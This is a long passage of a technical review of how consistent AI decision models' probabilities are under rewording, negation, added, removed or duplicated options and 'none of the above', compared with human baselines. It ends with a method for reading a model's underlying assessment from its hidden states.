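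| Add the same option in other words | 67 | 13 to 96 | 0 |
| Replace an option with "none of the other options" | 46 | 0 to 83 | 100 |
| Remove an option | 72 | 46 to 100 | 100 |
| Add an off-topic option | 87 | 25 to 100 | 100 |
| Negate the question in natural wording | 42 | 4 to 83 | 100 |
| Negate the question with a fixed template | 7 | 0 to 33 | 100 |

Models had the most trouble with negation. The template, "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?", is awkward even for people. The pass rate was six times as high with natural wording. In 87% of the failures with the template, the probabilities for a statement and its negation were both above or both below one-half. A program that acts on any probability above one-half would then accept both or reject both.

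Some of the removal failures may matter little in ordinary use. Each question had four options and the tests removed each in turn, so about a quarter of the tests removed the option the model rated most probable. If that option had a probability of 0.97, the required proportions among the other three depend on how the model divided the remaining 0.03.

The result for "none of the other options" depends on how one reads the phrase. JevBench treats it as equivalent to the option it replaced, which assumes that the right answer is always on the original list. But a model could reasonably read it as also covering unlisted possibilities, and so give it more probability than the old option had. Feng found that this reading could explain 59% of the failures. Counting those as passes would raise the pass rate from 46% to 78%, about the same as for the other changes.

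Feng also asked a separate yes/no question about each option ("Is it billing?") and compared the probabilities of "yes" with the probabilities from the list. The two sets matched in only 8% of tests. The possibility of an unlisted answer explains few of the mismatches, because the "yes" probabilities usually added up to more than one or were in different proportions from those in the list.

### Why a model that ignores its input scores 89.4

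The uniform model, which gives every answer to a question the same probability, passes 41 of the 50 relations. It assigns one-half to each answer to a yes/no question, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation always sum to one. It assigns one-quarter to each of four options, and removing one raises the other three to one-third each, which keeps their proportions equal. Rewording a question or asking it alongside others doesn't change the model's probabilities either.

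The model fails when the correct change in probabilities depends on what the options mean. If two of four equally likely options are merged, the merged option should have a probability of one-half, but the model gives each of the three resulting options a third. It scores 100 on four of JevBench's five groups. In the fifth, which contains the relations for merging, splitting and negation, it passes 8 of 17, or 47.1%. Its average across the groups is (4 × 100 + 47.1) / 5 = 89.4, although its accuracy is 39.8%, the rate for guessing.

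A developer could therefore raise a model's coherence by moving all its probabilities closer to equal, which changes no verdict but makes the probabilities less useful. So Feng reports coherence alongside accuracy and the Brier score, which penalises probabilities that are far from the true answers.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee coherence either. The 14 models built like ordinary text-generating language models had similar accuracy, from 82.4% to 89.2%, but their coherence ranged from 64.2 to 83.9. The most accurate model overall, OneJev-4B, ranked tenth for coherence.

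### Negation in larger models

JevBench did not include Jev or any general-purpose language model. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev and the general-purpose model Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items. Some items were about how two sentences relate, and others were about the conclusion of a set of medical passages. Each prompt defined three labels and stated that exactly one applied. The models had to say whether the label was X and, separately, whether it was not X.

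Li and colleagues used 480 pairs of questions and measured Qwen's probabilities in two ways, from its prediction of the next word and from a number in its reply.

| | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, next word | Qwen3.8-27B, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | 19% | 67% | 12% |
| Pairs with yes to both questions | 31 | 4 | 47 |
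| Pairs with no to both questions | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev's distance is about five times the 0.013 that random variation between identical requests would produce, so the inconsistency is real but fairly small. Its errors were largest when it was uncertain. The sum was off by an average of 0.142 when its answer to the first question was between 0.3 and 0.7, compared with 0.018 when that answer was below 0.1 or above 0.9.

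The probabilities Qwen gave to a statement and its negation usually added up to less than 1 when taken from its next-word predictions, and to more than 1 when Qwen stated them as numbers. Some of the incoherence therefore comes from how a tester extracts the probabilities, and results from a single method don't fully describe the model.

These larger models show a weaker form of the negation problem, not the near-total failure seen on JevBench's negation template. Even the weaker form may disappear in frontier models. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison with human judges by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed almost exactly to one.

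### Support theory

People's probabilities are also systematically inconsistent. According to Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. The theory predicts that people's probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to about one, but that their separate probabilities for three or more exhaustive possibilities sum to more than one. It also predicts that people judge a category more likely when its parts are listed. For the customer's message, people would tend to judge "engineering or retention" more likely than "not billing", although the two mean the same thing when there are only three teams.

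Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to nearly one, while its separate probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average. These results seem to fit the first two predictions, but a simpler explanation accounts for both. Jev gave single labels an average probability of 0.380, when consistency requires one-third. This excess of 0.047 is added once in a negation pair and three times across the three labels, which produces the extra 0.14. Qwen's next-word probabilities for the three labels summed to only 0.71, the opposite of the human pattern.

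Neither model showed the unpacking effect. Naming the two other labels instead of writing "not X" lowered the average probability by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen. This was a weak test, though. Unpacking may affect people by reminding them of possibilities they had overlooked, but every prompt here had already listed all three labels. The study also used only one wording for each form.

### Added and duplicated options in hosted models

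The strongest evidence on added options comes from *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, in which Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev with hypotheses and an analysis they had fixed in advance. They gave Jev customer questions to a bank, requests to a digital assistant and news stories. For each, they offered the right category and its closest rival, then added a third. They measured how far the log-odds, ln(P(right) / P(rival)), shifted when the third option was added. The shift should be zero if that option is irrelevant. They analysed the cases, roughly a quarter of the total, in which both original options had at least 5% of the probability in an earlier run.

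Adding an unrelated news topic to a banking or assistant question shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23 after random variation was removed, enough to turn an even split into about 55–45. The news topic received at most 0.1% of the probability, so it did not cause the shift by taking probability from the other options. Adding options similar to the right answer or the rival caused shifts of 0.24 to 0.32, but some of that may be legitimate, because a closely related category can narrow what the others mean.

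A reworded copy of the rival had the largest effect, and it tests the blue-bus problem directly.

| | Right category | Rival | Reworded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copy | 0.66 | 0.34 | – |
| After, if Luce's axiom held | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| After, if the copy only split the rival's share | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| After, observed average for Jev | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

With Jev, the right category lost only 0.016, which is close to what consistency requires. But Jev did not treat the two wordings as equivalent, since it gave the copy about a third of their combined share.

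Rajput and colleagues also tested Kev-4B, which scores options independently. Unrelated options hardly affected its proportions, but the reworded copy took a large share from the right category, as one would expect from this design. Its accuracy on close cases fell from 75% with two options to 58% with 255, where most of the added options were irrelevant. Jev's accuracy fell from 73% to 63%. The general model Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which reads the whole list in its prompt, was much less stable than either, and adding a single option caused shifts of 0.70 to 1.10.

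These shifts matter more for thresholds than for accuracy. With one extra option, Jev's accuracy over all the banking questions stayed at about 85% to 86%. Additions other than the copy changed 5% to 6% of verdicts, counting any question whose verdict changed in either of two orders. But a company that sets a threshold of 0.65 on a list of five teams can't assume it means the same thing on a list of fifty.

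Asking a separate yes/no question about each option removed almost all of the dependence on the list. However, taking the option with the highest yes probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking Jev to choose from the list.

Hosted models also divide probability unevenly between identical options. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions lists of five copies of one correct option, each with a different random ID. Each copy should receive a probability of 0.20. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities averaged 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev and 37 to 79 for the other two, which mostly chose the first copy. In one list, Jev's five probabilities were 0.43, 0.11, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.22.

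The models did better when Munot removed an option. On lists with several correct options, he removed the most probable one and compared the next one's new probability with the value expected if the remaining options kept their relative proportions. The average observed and expected probabilities differed by 0.01 to 0.13, although errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

Larger models are therefore also sensitive to added and duplicated options, but how sensitive they are varies too much for one model's JevBench score to predict another's sensitivity. The evidence on merging and splitting categories is narrower, because JevBench covers only small open models and none of the studies of larger models tested either change.

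### When the right option is missing

Tests of general language models more often remove the correct option. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the right answer to each exam question with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. On the English version of MMLU, accuracy fell from 89% to 65% for o3-mini, from 84% to 58% for GPT-4o and from 86% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

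Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did the same with medical exam questions in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A clinician checked 100 altered questions and confirmed that "None of the other answers" was correct in 68 of them. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini's from 96% to 79% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost 26 to 37 percentage points.

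Both studies take the losses as evidence that models rely more on familiar patterns than on reasoning. They argue that a model that had worked out the right treatment would notice that it was missing from the choices and pick the new option. The older models' very low scores do suggest a strong tendency to avoid that option.

But the altered question is also harder. A model can answer the original by recognising one good option, whereas the altered version requires it to reject all the others. Medical questions often ask for the best available step, so a second-best treatment may look like a reasonable answer even after a clinician has ruled it out. Sánchez Salido and colleagues also point out that "none of the others" is usually wrong in real exams, so avoiding it is a sensible habit. A useful control would put the same phrase in place of a wrong option and check whether accuracy stays the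 same.

A more recent test deals with two of these problems. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from 1,118 mathematics questions and told models to abstain if no listed option was valid. For each model, they looked only at questions it had answered correctly every time in the original form. The table shows how often each model still chose a wrong option.

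| Model | Wrong option chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 45.5 |

The instruction made a large difference. When the prompt mentioned only the scoring, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from assuming that one of the listed answers must be right. In a few of the remaining errors, the chosen option may have been defensible, although Kim and Jung filtered the questions to avoid this.

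GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 13.1% of the time when a wrong answer lost half a point and 13.2% of the time when it lost 2 points. A right answer earned 4 points and abstaining earned 0, so guessing raised the expected score if the chance of being right was above 11% under the smaller penalty or 33% under the larger one. Either the model gave its wrong answers a very high probability of being right, or it did not adjust to the penalty.

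Models may do better in mathematics because they can calculate the answer and compare it with the listed options. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option for 42.2% of the questions it had reliably solved. Results also vary by model. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), eleven models were allowed to answer "none" after the correct answer had been deleted, and the rate at which they gave a false answer instead ranged from 12% to 97.5%. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that on one set of questions, the small model Qwen2.5-7B chose "None of the Above" only 3.2% of the time when it was correct, and usually chose a well-known name instead.

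Decision models are less likely to choose "none of the above" when the wrong options are plausible. Munot added "none of the above" to lists with no correct option. Jev, d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose it at least 93% of the time when the other options were random. When the options were articles of the European Convention on Human Rights and the court had found no violation, they chose it only 37%, 7% and 17% of the time, respectively. These cases are difficult because the applicant always alleges a violation, so one of the articles will look relevant.

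When a list has no correct option and no "none" option, a decision model's confidence gives little indication of the problem. The three models' average confidence in their choice on such lists was between 0.49 and 0.87. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found the same problem in six video question-answering models, whose confidence hardly fell after the right answer was removed. GPT-6 Luna Decisions has one safeguard, which is that it can refuse to answer. It refused 46% of the lists made from random options.

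Porcedda (2026) argues in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* that even a choice between "True" and "False" can leave out an option. He gave Jev 365 questions in which the exact probability of a statement was known. Jev's yes/no answers were off by 8 percentage points on average, but its choices between "True" and "False" were off by 24. Porcedda suggests that Jev internally divides its probability between true, false and uncertain, and that the forced choice discards the uncertain part. With shares of 0.40, 0.23 and 0.37, for example, "True" would receive 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.23), or 0.63. The difference between the two question types is well supported, but the explanation is more speculative because he inferred the uncertain share from a fitted curve that subtracts it entirely from the probability of "False".

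Adding a "none" option can change answers even when the list was already adequate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) added one to questions about escalation and arms control, and let frontier models write their own recommendation instead. The models did so in 19% of responses on escalation and 39% on other subjects, but human coders could match most of these recommendations to a listed option, often with a condition attached. A company that adds "none of these" to its list of teams should therefore read a sample of the messages put there before concluding that a team is missing.

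## How people fare on the same tests

Calling a model brittle usually implies that a careful person would have kept the same answer, but this is only an assumption without a human baseline. If people also change their answers after an edit, the edit may have changed the question's meaning, the cases may be borderline, or people may have the same weakness as the model.

People and models are hard to compare fairly because a tester can ask a model fifty versions of the same question, each in a fresh conversation, but a person who sees the second version will remember the first. Most human experiments therefore give each version to a different group and compare the groups. Like average accuracy, a group comparison can miss changes in individual answers that cancel out.

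### Changing the instructions for people and models

The most direct comparison comes from Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* They asked five open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon3 7B and Mistral 7B) to rate how offensive or polite a text was, detect irony and identify emotions. For each task, they wrote about 40 variants of the instructions. They expected people to ignore some changes, such as typos and differences in punctuation or category order, but to be affected by others, such as new category names, added definitions or the sentence "Respond fast!"

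Each model answered every question 100 times under each variant. The human study covered only the offensiveness and emotion tasks, with the original instructions and nine variants for each. Ten people in the United States judged each text under each variant. Each person saw only one version of the instructions per task and judged 20 texts.

The table shows how far the distribution of answers shifted from that under the original instructions, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The model figures are averages over the five models. An asterisk marks a statistically significant shift in people's answers.

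| Change to the instructions | Offensiveness: models | Offensiveness: people | Emotion: models | Emotion: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a conjunction | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ask for care | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.34* |
| Reorder the categories | 0.27 | 0.32* | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Misspell category names | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.34* |
| Capitalise category names | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
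| Ask for a confidence score | 0.35 | 0.33* | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Ask for an explanation | – | – | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Define the task | – | – | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Define the task and the categories | 0.27 | 0.33* | – | – |
| Use stronger or weaker category names | 0.33 | 0.33* | – | – |
| Use a finer or coarser set of categories | 0.47 | 0.35* | – | – |
| Replace category names with synonyms | – | – | 0.42 | 0.44* |

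People seem to shift more than models on average (0.32 against 0.22), but most of this is probably noise. The figure for people is about 0.3 even when only a conjunction changes, because two groups of ten people will differ by chance far more than two sets of 100 model answers. Li, Papay and Klinger acknowledge this problem. Giving the original instructions to a second group of ten would have measured this noise directly.

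The significance tests are more informative. New category names changed the answers of both people and models, capital letters affected only the models, and changing a conjunction affected neither. Li, Papay and Klinger conclude that typos and reversed order affect people less than models, but each of these changes significantly shifted people's answers in one of the two tasks. Asking for careful answers shifted people's answers about emotion but hardly affected the models.

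Some of the human shifts may not be real. The statistical tests treat every judgement as independent, but each person judged 20 texts, so a few unusually harsh raters in one group could produce a difference. About one of the 18 comparisons would also pass the 5% threshold by chance. The results for reordering, confidence scores and care passed only that threshold, so they are the least certain.

People and models both reacted to new category names, but this is also weak evidence that they share a fault, because people should distribute their answers differently when a list offers finer grades or stronger words. The models' reaction to capital letters is harder to defend, since it was several times as large as their reaction to a changed conjunction. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, shifted least overall. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about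 current frontier models.

### Changing one's mind about borderline cases

Asking the same people twice gives a baseline for human inconsistency. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, had thirty students decide whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, then decide again in a second session. When the category was furniture, for example, the students were consistent about clear members, such as chairs, and clear non-members, such as cucumbers, but often changed their minds about items in between, such as bookends.

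About 12% of answers changed between the sessions. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* gives a rate of up to 22% for borderline questions, such as whether an olive is a fruit. Hampton reanalysed the 1978 data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the chance of a "yes" rose with how typical the item was, mostly following a threshold curve. Unfamiliar items were among the exceptions.

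Even if 22% of answers changed, that is well below the 50% expected if each student had picked yes or no at random each time. If each student gave a preferred answer 87% of the time, about 23% of answers would change (2 × 0.87 × 0.13). Many students therefore probably leaned one way on borderline items, though some may just have remembered their first answer. Disagreement between people can make each person look less stable than they are.

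Models also change their answers more often on doubtful cases, as they did in the study of Reddit posts. Some models, however, vary much less than people when asked the same question again. Jev almost always repeated its verdict, although its questions had clearer answers than many of those given to the students. But swapping "yes" and "no" changed about a third of its decisions, so a model that answers a repeated question consistently isn't necessarily more robust than a person.

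### Widening a category as its members become rare

People's category boundaries can also move in a consistent direction. In 2018, Levari and colleagues showed people a series of dots ranging from blue to purple and asked them to name the colour of each. For some participants, the share of blue dots gradually fell to as little as 6%. These participants started to call ambiguous dots "blue" that they would earlier have called "purple". This effect is known as prevalence-induced concept change, and warnings and payments for consistency did not remove it. It also appeared when people judged whether faces looked trustworthy and whether conduct was moral.

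Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, question how general the effect is. They cite research in which it appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's. The contrast is less clear than that, because the title of the study of men reports an effect for muscular bodies and none for thin ones. The effect appears mainly when people get no feedback on whether their answers are right, and feedback can reverse it. A later experiment by Levari reduced or removed the effect by widening the range of examples in the rare category, which suggests that people judge each item relative to the others they have seen.

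If abusive messages become rarer, a content moderator may start to flag milder ones and conclude that the problem hasn't improved. A model that judges a long series of messages in one conversation could drift in the same way, but a model that receives each message in a separate request can't, because it has no record of the earlier ones.

Albrecht and Spektor tested a small neural network that processes items in sequence, and they report the opposite bias, towards the common category. On a test set where one category was rare, the network identified only 61% of the items labelled as rare. However, the network's category boundary may not have moved. About a tenth of the 999 items came from the rare half of the range, but 161 carried the rare label, apparently because chance partly determined the labels near the midpoint. The network put about 99 items in the rare category, which nearly matches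 the number drawn from the rare half. The network was also far simpler than a language model, and Albrecht and Spektor accept that more complex systems might behave like people.

### Context that changes moral judgement

Psychologists also know of details that reliably change people's moral judgements. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) adds such details to ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, the collection that Shaw and colleagues used to test emotional distractors. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One version adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with "your family".

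The researchers gave the dilemmas to 22 models, and gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. Each person saw only one version of each dilemma. The table shows the average increase, in percentage points, in how often models and people chose the action that breaks a moral rule. The model averages come from 108 dilemmas.

| Added context | People | 15 open models | 7 closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of breaking the rule | 8.3 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
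| Vivid suffering | 10.5 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| A close relationship | 12.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that different details matter most to people and to models, but the evidence for this is limited. The 95% intervals for people run from about 4 to 13 points for benefits, 4 to 18 for suffering and 5 to 19 for relationships, so the ranking of details for people could easily change in a larger survey. The participants were also mostly young Europeans and were told to follow their first intuition.

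It is also uncertain whether models and people shift on the same dilemmas. GPT-4o mini's shifts correlated with the human shifts at between 0.28 and 0.50, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at between 0.09 and 0.40. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation needs to be at least about 0.45 to be statistically significant.

None of these shifts is clearly a mistake. Many people think they owe more to their family than to strangers, and preventing further crimes is a reason to act. The screams are closer to a distractor, since anyone would expect hostages to be frightened, but even they may convey how badly the hostages are suffering. Sauter and Schirmer leave open whether human-like sensitivity is desirable. They contrast it with refusing to answer dilemmas and with applying rules consistently whatever the context. They did not test morally irrelevant additions as a control, so part of the models' shift could come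 from the change in the text itself.

Many of the dilemmas were close calls for people, which makes choices easier to shift. With no added context, 57% of people's choices broke the rule, and in 60% of the dilemmas people split 70–30 or closer. Models with more near-even preferences also tended to reverse more decisions. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were usually decisive without the added context and still reversed their choices often, so close calls can't explain all of the reversals.

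### Context and unclear categories

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested more directly whether context matters most when the category is unclear. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, they asked twelve models to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. They based their predictions on a theory of human choice in which people first decide what kind of purchase they are making. Someone who sees jam as a luxury gives more weight to quality, and someone who sees it as a staple to price.

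The researchers added a sentence that suggested either a treat or a practical purchase. Every model chose the premium version more often when the sentence suggested a treat, and on average the models chose it more than twice as often.

In the seven Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, these sentences had the largest effect on products that were neither clearly practical, like dish soap, nor clearly for pleasure, like watercolour paints. A fixed shift in log-odds would also change more choices where a model was close to undecided, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the models were categorising the purchases. But the added sentences also shifted the models' log-odds more when their original preference was weak, which a fixed shift would not explain.

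The theory also predicts that seeing a purchase as a treat makes a buyer care less about price and more about quality, but only 26% of the combinations of model and sentence type produced both changes. The comparison with people is indirect because no people answered the same questions, and the predictions about them come from the theory and earlier experiments.

As with the moral dilemmas, much of the added context was relevant. For example, a shopper considering an upgrade probably wants a better product. The detail closest to a distractor was whether the money came from a gift card or a current account, since the shopper kept any unspent balance either way. This detail had the smallest effect, but the gift card still raised the rate of premium choices by 36%. Step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the overall effect of context in the Qwen models, and increased it in two of them.

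Before asking about a product, the researchers showed the models eight other purchases. The models chose the premium version 74% of the time when all eight were treats, compared with 49% when all eight were practical. They thus leaned towards the kind of purchase they had seen most, whereas participants in Levari's blue-dot study became more willing to use the category they had seen least. The tasks differ too much to settle whether language models show the human effect, but this result is a reason not to assume that they do.

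### How reliable the human findings are

The human evidence is weakest for influences unrelated to the question, such as a bad smell in the room. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015), Landy and Goodwin combined experiments on whether unrelated disgust makes people judge others more harshly. They found a very small average effect, which disappeared after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

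Effects of wording have replicated more reliably. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated thirteen psychology experiments in dozens of samples. They clearly replicated the classic finding that people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost, but not the findings of two experiments on incidental exposure, one to a flag and one to images of money.

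Emotional distractors made GPT-4.1 judge other people much more harshly, but they seem to affect human judgements far less. This suggests that the model did not simply pick up a human weakness from its training text. Sensitivity to wording is much more likely to be something that people and models share.

### Whether a shared weakness excuses a model

The strongest argument for excusing a model's errors when people make them too is that the alternative to the model is often a person. If a company's clerks would misroute as many refund requests as the model does, replacing them with the model makes the service no less accurate. Requiring the model to meet a standard that nobody meets could then mean rejecting an improvement.

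But equal error rates can have different consequences. Suppose three clerks each misjudge 10% of messages, independently of one another. A majority vote among them would be wrong on only 2.8%. Three copies of a model with the same error rate that always gives the same answer would still be wrong on 10%. Real clerks share some biases, so a vote would help less than this. Still, a customer who appeals to a second clerk has a chance of a different judgement.

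Scale also makes a weakness easier to exploit. A sentence that misleads a model can work on every copy of it, while one that misleads a human moderator may fail with the next. An attacker can also test thousands of sentences on a model, but a person would get tired or suspicious.

These faults can be easier to correct in models than in people. Levari's participants kept widening their category even after a warning, and an employer cannot make a clerk forget the order in which the options appeared. A developer can average a model's answers over several orders or use neutral category names. Where such a remedy works and is practical, the fact that people have the same weakness is no reason to leave it in the model.

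## Whether a changed answer means a changed assessment

Suppose a company asks a model whether the double-charge message belongs with billing, and the model answers "yes". The company then asks whether the message belongs with a team other than billing, and the model again answers "yes", contradicting its first answer. The model may have changed its assessment, which is what its internal states indicate about the message, or it may have kept the same assessment and given the wrong word for it. A developer can often fix a wrong word by changing the answer format, but a wrong assessment calls for a better model or a clearer input.

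### Three explanations of a flip

The model may have followed a surface cue, such as a familiar category name, an option's position or an incidental word in the question. Its assessment may have stayed the same, but it expressed that assessment wrongly. Or it may have been nearly indifferent between the options, so that any small influence could change its answer. The table shows what to expect in each case.

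| | Surface cue | Wrong expression | Near-indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | Few flips, if the cue was a name | Few flips, if the trouble was a reversed "yes" or "no" | About as many flips as with familiar names |
| The same question again | Same verdict | Same verdict | Verdict may vary from run to run |
| Confident cases | Can flip | Can flip | Rarely flip |
| Internal measurements | Little sign of the case, or a signal that moves with the cue | A clear signal that stays the same | A weak signal in both versions |

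Following a cue and expressing an assessment wrongly look alike in behaviour, so they are hard to distinguish without internal measurements. They can also occur together, as they seem to have in Laya's yes/no flips. Laya rarely flipped with neutral names, which rules out near-indifference as the main cause. It could still tell the cases apart, so the familiar names probably determined how it reported the difference.

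### Confident cases and repeated questions

Many flips after rewording or reordering occur in close cases, as expected if the model is nearly indifferent between the options. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a small gap between the two leading options distinguished questions whose answers flipped after reordering from those whose answers didn't, with a median AUC of 0.85. This held even among questions the model got wrong in every order, so the gap doesn't merely reflect accuracy. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on altered French text and found that right answers became wrong most often in the quarter of cases where the original lead was smallest.

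*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) found the same pattern in decision models. On one question, Jev switched between "Can't be determined" and "the physician" when the order changed, with confidence of 0.43 and 0.34. On another, it chose "the physician" in both orders, with confidence of 0.94 and 0.92. Flipped answers had lower average confidence than stable ones in 79 of the 82 model-dataset pairs with any flips. Two runs with different random seeds agreed on all 454,372 decisions with a confidence of at least 0.7.

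A simple model explains why close cases flip. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) studied models that handle images and text, and measured each case's margin m₀, the lead of "yes" over "no". Adding irrelevant text changed the margin to roughly

m = a·m₀ + b

The verdict is "yes" when m is above zero, so the boundary moves from m₀ = 0 to m₀ = −b/a. For example, with a = 0.9 and b = −0.45, the new boundary is at 0.5, so a case that led by 0.3 flips to "no", while one that led by 2 stays at "yes". With the same a and b = −4.5, every "yes" with a lead below 5 would flip, including many confident ones. How close a case must be to flip therefore depends on how far the edit shifts m, and a misleading category name can shift it much further than a stray sentence.

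Zhang, Ye and Zha could predict the flip rate of their decision models in each tenth of the cases by assuming that a rewrite shifts every margin by a small, nearly constant amount. The models' confidence predicted stability better than correctness. On two of the three tasks, average confidence was 0.67 to 0.86 for decisions that were stable but wrong, compared with 0.54 to 0.66 for decisions that flipped.

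Near-indifference is harder to check in an ordinary language model. Llama 3.3 70B's average confidence was between 0.85 and 1.00 for every group of decisions, whether stable or fragile, right or wrong. The link between close cases and flips also doesn't prove that uncertainty causes the flips, and *One Bias Score, Two Factors* leaves that question open. A model that doesn't understand a question might both rate the options as nearly equal and choose between them by position.

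### Reading an assessment from hidden states

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test for wrong expression. They looked for the assessment in the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Their four main models, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each answered questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and trivia, and then judged whether their own answers were correct.

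The method starts with a readout, a formula that turns a hidden state into a single score. Jang and colleagues recorded the final layer's state h just before the model gave its verdict on "Is the proposed answer correct?" They put the numbers on a common scale and computed

w = (average h for correct answers) − (average h for incorrect answers)

The score for a new case is the dot product of w and h, written w·h. On questions not used to compute w, this score separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.815. The AUC fell to 0.650 when the question was changed to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" and w stayed the same.

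An invented state with only two numbers shows how a model's reply can change without any change in its assessment. The first number is 1 if the model assesses the answer it was given as right and −1 if it assesses it as wrong. The second is 1 if the model is about to say "yes" and −1 if it is about to say "no".

| | State, ordinary question | State, negated question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
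| Right answer | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 2) |
| Wrong answer | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, −2) |

The ordinary question gives w = (2, 2), which scores right answers 4 and wrong answers −4. Under the negated question, both score 0, so the readout can't separate them. But the differences in the last column involve only the second number. If we remove that number from the readout, w becomes (2, 0), and right and wrong answers score 2 and −2 under either question.

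A real hidden state has no single number for the next word, so Jang and colleagues had to estimate which directions to remove. For each input, they subtracted the state under one instruction from the state under another. Because the input was the same both times, the difference reflects the change of instruction. They subtracted the average difference and applied singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They kept only as many directions as came out nearly the same in two separate halves of the data, typically eight. If E is the matrix whose columns are these directions, the cleaned readout is

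w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w

where I is the identity matrix, so the formula takes away the part of w that lies along those directions. Finding E requires no correct answers, which is why the title calls the subspace "label-free".

The researchers also kept the tested instruction out of E. For correctness, they drew E from answer formats such as yes/no, true/false and A/B, together with ordinary and negated questions about entailment (whether one statement follows from another) and about whether a response is safe. For those two tasks, the negated questions in E came from correctness instead.

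### Results for correctness, entailment and safety

The table gives the AUC of the model's own verdict and of three readouts. The readout in the last column was fitted directly on that row's instruction, so its AUC indicates how well a simple readout could perform under that instruction.

| Task | Instruction | Verdict | Original readout | Cleaned readout | Readout fitted on this instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
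| Correctness | Ordinary question | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
| Correctness | Negated question | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Correctness | "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Entailment | Ordinary question | 0.864 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Entailment | Negated question | 0.627 | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Entailment | "No" means entailed | 0.514 | 0.661 | 0.858 | 0.846 |
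| Safety | Ordinary question | 0.894 | 0.903 | 0.902 | 0.903 |
| Safety | Negated question | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |
| Safety | "No" means safe | 0.793 | 0.522 | 0.885 | 0.894 |

Under the negated safety question, removing the shared directions raised the readout's AUC from 0.480 to 0.891. This improved the measurement, not the model's answers. The verdicts had fallen only from 0.894 to 0.782, so the gap of about 0.11 between the verdict and the cleaned readout is a better measure than the readout's increase of what the model failed to express. For entailment, the gap is 0.20.

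Two of the individual results show the difference clearly.

| Model and questions | Verdict, ordinary | Verdict, negated | Original readout, negated | Cleaned readout, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, TriviaQA | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.174 | 0.829 |
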